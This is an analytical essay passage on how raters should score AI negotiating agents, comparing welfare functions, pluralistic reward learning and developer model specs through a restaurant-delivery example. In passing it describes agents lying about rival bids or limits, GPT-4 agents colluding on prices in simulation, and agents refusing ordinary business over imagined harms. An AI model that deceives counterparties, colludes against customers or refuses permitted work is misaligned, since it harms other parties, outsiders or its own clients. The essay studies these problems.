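| Q: daytime deliveries at an ordinary fee | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| R: night deliveries that wake the street | 8 | 6 | −6 |
| T: a long exclusive contract | 2 | 13 | 0 |

Raters who score only the client's gain will favour P. To score both sides, they need a welfare function, and the usual ones can rank deals differently. These include the sum of the two payoffs, the worse-off side's payoff, and the Nash product, which multiplies the two payoffs so that a deal scores badly if either side gets almost nothing.

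| Rule | P | Q | R | T | Best deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's gain | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 | P |
| Sum of both sides | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | T |
| Nash product | 9 | 30 | 48 | 26 | R |
| Worse-off side | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | R |
| Nash product, no harm to outsiders allowed | 9 | 30 | – | 26 | Q |

T has the highest sum, although the restaurant gets only 2. This seems more reasonable if the payoffs are money and the parties can pay each other. The company could pay the restaurant 7.5 to sign T, leaving the restaurant with 9.5 and the company with 5.5, and both would be better off than under P or Q. Without such a payment, maximizing the sum requires the restaurant's agent to give up 7 points so that the company can gain 12.

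R does well on both the Nash product and the worse-off side's score because neither includes the neighbours. Compared with Q, R raises the restaurant and the company's combined score by 3 points and lowers the neighbours' score by 6.

Adding the neighbours to these formulas is difficult. The sum of all three payoffs still favours T. The Nash product is zero for P, Q and T, because the neighbours gain nothing from any of them. The worst-off party's payoff is also zero under all three deals and under no deal. A more practical approach is to limit harm to outsiders and then choose among the remaining deals. If no harm is allowed, the Nash product calculated without the neighbours favours Q.

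*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to decisions that affect several people, maximising total welfare subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. It applies the method to human preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, language-model replies and trolley problems.

Raters can't score conduct from the table, because any of the four deals could follow from an honest or a dishonest negotiation. They would need to read the messages.

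### Changing the units changes the winner

Tripling only the restaurant's payoffs doesn't change how the restaurant ranks the deals, but the deal with the highest sum is now R instead of T.

| Rule | P (27, 1) | Q (18, 5) | R (24, 6) | T (6, 13) | Best deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both sides | 28 | 23 | 30 | 19 | R |
| Nash product | 27 | 90 | 144 | 78 | R |
| Worse-off side | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | R and T tie |

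The option with the highest Nash product stays the same because every score triples. With harm to outsiders ruled out, Q still has the highest product. The option with the highest sum of all three parties' payoffs changes from T to P.

Tripling the numbers might only mean that the restaurant's owner uses a scale from 0 to 30 where others use 0 to 10, in which case the change shouldn't matter. It might also mean that the restaurant is close to bankruptcy and each improvement in the terms matters three times as much. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of welfare. Nobody can observe two people's welfare on a common scale, and a person's choice between two deals shows only which one they prefer. Money doesn't solve the problem, since 100 euros matters more to some people than to others.

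The Nash product avoids the problem because a meaningless change in the scale of one party's units doesn't affect how it ranks outcomes. For the same reason, it would not reflect the restaurant's real desperation.

It does depend on where zero lies. If a developer adds a constant $c$ to both sides' payoffs $a$ and $b$, the product becomes

$$(a+c)(b+c) = ab + c(a+b) + c^2$$

As $c$ grows, the middle term dominates the comparison, so ranking by the product becomes more like ranking by the sum. In the original example, R scores $48+14c+c^2$ and T scores $26+15c+c^2$, so T ranks higher once $c$ exceeds 22.

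In a negotiation, the natural zero for each party is what it gets if the talks fail. Raters can help locate it by comparing each deal with no deal. But the parties may dispute what that fallback is. If the company has another offer worth 4 points, its gains from Q, R and T fall to 1, 2 and 9, and it would refuse P. The Nash products are now 6, 16 and 18, so T wins. The company therefore has a reason to invent a rival offer, just as the seller did in the van sale.

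### Learning each party's preferences separately

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons in a single reward model is still choosing a welfare function. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with three options and two equally large groups. One group values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data, each option wins half of its comparisons against each other option, so a reward model can't identify B as the compromise. If the data show which group made each choice, a developer can learn the two sets of values separately and then apply a welfare function. B scores highest on the Nash product and on the worse-off group's payoff, while all three options tie on the sum.

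Zhong's team use a formula that contains all three rules as special cases. For $M$ parties with positive payoffs $v_1,\dots,v_M$, welfare is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the average, which ranks options as the sum does, so a developer who takes an average has chosen $\alpha = 1$, perhaps without thinking about it. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options as the Nash product does. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off party counts. In the restaurant example, with the original payoffs and the neighbours left out, T wins when $\alpha$ is above about 0.78, and R wins below that.

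The method learns a separate reward function for each party but assumes that all of them depend on a few shared features. In a negotiation, these might be the price, the delivery time and the level of noise. With $n$ comparisons per party, $d$ measured features and $r$ underlying ones, the error in a party's estimated rewards is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

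where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The middle term shrinks as $M$ grows, because each party's comparisons help to identify the shared features. The method then chooses a policy using cautious estimates of the rewards. The guarantee for the final policy shrinks with more data at the same rate under all three welfare functions, so protecting the worst-off party doesn't require a different order of magnitude of data.

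In a simulation with 24 parties in three groups, this method lost less welfare than estimating each party's rewards independently. Pooled reward models still fell well short on welfare even with thousands of comparisons from each party. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest, but weighting all parties equally in the pool didn't fix the problem. This suggests that the main fault was discarding who made each choice.

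The theory doesn't settle how to compare the parties' welfare. Zhong and colleagues fix the zero point by adding the same constant to all rewards. The constant cancels out of every comparison, so it can't be inferred from the data. They note that a different constant may change which policy ranks highest. They also give the parties equal weight and call this a normative choice. Their guarantees assume honest answers, and their simulation had no human raters.

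Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* why pooled comparisons can also hide the size of a gain. Suppose one person gains 4.6 points from choosing deal A over deal B, while two people lose 1.07 points each. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first person would choose A 99% of the time, and the other two would each choose it 26% of the time. The average is 50%, the same as if all three were indifferent, even though A is better by about 2.5 points in total.

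In the theoretical models that Halpern and colleagues survey, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough, under certain assumptions, to recover the mixture of preferences in a population. The time a person takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Anyone collecting ratings of negotiations should record which party each rating represents and ask each rater more than one question.

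### Why an agent might serve only its client

The best argument for scoring only the client's gain is that the other side can protect its own interests. The delivery company has its own agent and can reject any deal that leaves it worse off. Even P gives it 1 point more than no deal. If both agents bargain hard, each can focus on the interests it knows best and doesn't have to guess what the other side wants. Such guesses can be poor, as they were in the web domain experiment.

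A loyal agent is also easier to hold to account, because the restaurant's owner can compare the result with the instructions. If the agent had accepted T for the sake of total welfare, the owner would have to trust the agent's estimate that the company gained 13.

This argument depends on the agents being roughly equal. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse terms without clearly noticing, so a client's acceptance doesn't show that their agent protected them. Someone who can't afford a strong agent may face a company that uses the best one available for thousands of similar contracts. The option to walk away also does little to protect a tenant who has to move out on Friday. Consent obtained through a false claim about a rival bid is even weaker.

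Above all, outsiders never get the chance to refuse. Scoring the client's gain protected the neighbours in this example only because P was available. If the company rules out P, raters following the same instruction will score R above Q, by 8 to 6, and the neighbours will lose 6.

### Why it might serve both sides

People who use agents to trade will often be buyers one day and sellers the next. Someone who doesn't know which side they will be on could reasonably judge a rule by its average result. If they are equally likely to be the restaurant or the company, the averages are 5 for P, 5.5 for Q, 7 for R and 7.5 for T. A cautious person might prefer R to T, giving up half a point on average to avoid the risk of getting only 2. If they were equally likely to be the restaurant, the company or one of the neighbours, R would have the lowest average, at 2.7.

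This reasoning fits a market for used furniture better than a labour market, where the same firm is always the employer. An applicant who knows they will never be the employer has no selfish reason to accept a rule that averages both sides' welfare.

A developer, however, may supply agents to both sides, and then it has a commercial interest in the clients' joint welfare that neither client shares. In the price negotiations described earlier, replacing GPT-5.4 with the specially trained buyer cost the seller more than it earned the buyer. If both parties were customers of one developer, training every buyer this way would leave its customers worse off on average.

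But many clients wouldn't want this agent. A restaurant owner who learned that the agent had turned down P in favour of T, without payment in return, would probably look for another provider. Selfish partners can also exploit unconditional cooperators, as the training in Trust-and-Split showed.

The other side can exploit a welfare function by exaggerating. During training, a simulation can supply the true payoffs, but a finished agent has to infer them from what it hears. Suppose the agent chooses the deal with the highest Nash product, after rejecting any that harm outsiders. By this rule the best deal is Q, which gives the company 5 points, but the company would rather have 13 from T. If it claims that T is worth 16, T's product appears to be 32, which beats Q's 30, and the restaurant gets 2 points instead of 6. The company has to overstate T in particular, because multiplying all its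 payoffs by ten wouldn't change which deal has the highest product.

A developer could let each client decide how much weight the agent gives the other side, but training may make this difficult. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models from three families to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models increasingly took that side by default and became worse at taking the opposite side when instructed to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed it. Further training only on recognising the right answer restored much of the lost ability. The experiments used everyday dilemmas, not negotiations, but they suggest that a developer who trains an agent on one welfare function should check whether it can still follow a client who wants another.

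### What outsiders pay when agents get along

Price collusion is a clear case in which a good result for the participants is bad for everyone else. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and didn't ask them to collude. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, partly because they appeared to avoid starting price wars. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

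GPT-4 is an old model, and a simulated market leaves out much of what happens in a real one. Newer models can probably do this at least as well, since those in the *CoopEval* experiments often cooperated when they met the same partner repeatedly.

A small example shows how a training signal could encourage this. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 10 euros. Sixty customers would pay up to 22 euros for it and forty would pay up to 14. The sellers split the customers equally.

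| Both sellers charge | Profit per seller | Customers' total gain | Everyone's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 euros | 100 | 680 | 880 |
| 18 euros | 240 | 240 | 720 |

At the higher price of 18 euros, forty customers buy nothing and the rest pay 6 euros more. Raters would prefer this outcome whether they scored it for one seller or for both, using the sum, the Nash product or the worse-off seller's profit. They would prefer the lower price only if they counted the customers. A summed reward for the sellers could even be worse than an own-payoff reward, since it removes the incentive to undercut each other that normally brings prices down.

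Including outsiders requires deciding whose losses count. If the restaurant hires one delivery company, a rival loses the chance of a contract, so a ban on any loss to outsiders would forbid nearly every deal. Most people would say that the neighbours have a claim to sleep but that the rival has no claim to the restaurant's business. The ban therefore needs a list of protected interests, or a limit on how much harm is acceptable. If that limit lets raters accept a loss of 6 points to the neighbours, the Nash product favours R again.

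Raters also need to be told what happened to the outsiders. A record of the conversation may not mention the neighbours, and a product's price doesn't show how many customers went without it. In a simulation, the developer can calculate these effects and add them to the record. In real interactions, raters often have to predict them. A vague duty to consider everyone could then lead an agent to refuse ordinary business because of remote or imagined harms.

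### Scoring how agents behave

Judging conduct avoids most of these calculations. Raters check whether the agents told the truth, kept their promises and respected the other side's right to refuse. They don't have to decide how many points of the company's gain are worth one of the restaurant's, or even whether P is fair. Buyers and sellers can accept the same rules without knowing which role they will have next time. An honest agent also leaves the parties better informed, which makes their consent more meaningful.

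Raters need private information to catch lies like the buyer's false claim about its limit in the cologne sale. The developer could show raters both sides' limits after the negotiation if the clients agreed or the negotiation was simulated. Raters would also need a definition of dishonesty that covers borderline cases, such as an agent that answers every question about worn brakes by praising the engine.

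The penalty has to be large enough to matter. Suppose that a lie raises the restaurant's payoff from 6 to 9, as it would if it turned Q into P, and that raters catch such lies with probability $p$. If the reward is the client's gain minus a deduction $d$ for each lie they catch, lying stops paying when

$$p\,d > 3$$

The deduction must exceed 3 points if raters catch every lie, and 6 if they catch half. But a larger deduction doesn't make raters better at spotting lies, and training could produce lies they catch less often.

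Good conduct also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. An honest agent with a stronger model can still get P, and two honest agents can still agree on R without asking the neighbours. The sellers in the pricing example could charge 18 euros without making a false statement or even communicating. To cover this case, rules of conduct would have to protect outsiders, for example by banning price coordination. Raters applying such a rule would again be judging effects on welfare, though indirectly, because someone wrote the rule with those effects in mind.

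### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls those whose instructions Claude should act on its "principals": Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on Claude, and its users. Other people and agents in a conversation are non-principals, though Claude should still care about the wellbeing of the humans among them. When Claude negotiates for a principal, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" "without representing their interests".

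When two AI agents negotiate, the same document classes the agent on the other side as a non-principal, even if it is another instance of Claude. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent.

This standard would let the restaurant's agent pursue P as long as it didn't lie. It would clearly rule out the false bid in the van sale and the false limit in the cologne sale. It is less clear whether taking 9 of the 10 available points counts as considerate. Raters would need examples, because one might take "considerate" to mean polite, while another might think it includes a duty to leave the company a decent share.

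The constitution directly shapes Claude's training, Anthropic says, but the model's behaviour may not always match it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revision of the company's own standard on 29 October 2026, with guidance organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the approach. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These values give some standing to the neighbours, who take no part in the conversation, but they don't determine how many points of gain for the restaurant would justify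 a loss to the neighbours.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to an older one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with the difficult cases. One such case is a deal that benefits both parties and moderately harms a third.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also argues against going further, because if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair objection to a developer quietly training every agent to maximise total welfare. But training an agent to count only its client's gain is also a moral choice, and the other people affected have no more say in it.

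Both documents describe how a model should behave, but someone still has to write the instructions for raters and decide what a rater should do with R.

### Who should choose the rule

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers a way to make that choice openly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, begin with the stakeholders, everyone an AI system will affect. Ideally, all of their preferences would count, but where that isn't feasible, developers could ask a representative sample or let stakeholders elect or appoint others to answer on their behalf. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. By this standard, the neighbours should help shape the rule for the delivery contract, even though they aren't a party to it.

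The paper proposes two ways to add an explicit rule for combining people's preferences to preference training. In one, a jury ranks the possible outputs, and a voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. In the other, a model predicts how each member of a representative population would rate an output, and a welfare function combines the predicted ratings into the reward. Both require the developer to write the rule down, so others can see it and object to it.

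Theory doesn't determine which rule to use for combining raters' views. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting methods produce three different winners. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accepts the same premise, that disagreement will persist and the task is to find a principled way to combine views. Halpern and colleagues add that a well-chosen rule can still fail once a reward model has to generalise from limited features. They cite a proof that such a model can rank one output above another that every rater preferred. A developer should therefore test the deals the trained agent makes as well as the rule.

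Conitzer's team also consider giving different groups their own AI systems instead of forcing them to share one. This would respect the groups' differences, but the systems might then conflict. They suggest avoiding AIs with competing goals where possible, or designing them to make conflict less likely. Agents that represent a restaurant and a delivery company can't avoid competing goals, so only the second suggestion applies to them.

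Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that can give raters' answers weight. Raters can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide, because they represent the people the system will affect.

These roles call for different raters and different checks. Raters judging whether the restaurant's agent lied rely mostly on evidence, so they should see the private limits, and disagreement between them is a sign of error. How much noise the neighbours should put up with depends more on who has the right to decide. A representative group should answer that question, and disagreement within it may reflect real differences that the developer has no right to filter out. Raters checking whether a message follows company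 policy are applying the developer's judgement, so the developer can correct them.

Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each. For the delivery contract, raters could separately score the restaurant's gain, the company's gain, the harm to the neighbours and the honesty of the messages. That would leave the choice of welfare function open. If raters were asked a single question such as "Which negotiation went better?", one would score the fee, another the manners and a third the noise, and nobody could separate their answers afterwards.

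Coyne also warns against presenting the developer's own decisions as the public's. If a company selects raters who already agree with it, or overrules them when they don't, it can't claim that the raters exercised authority. The same applies to the welfare function. If a developer asks a representative panel to rate thousands of deals but privately decides to add up the ratings, the developer, not the panel, has chosen between Q and T.
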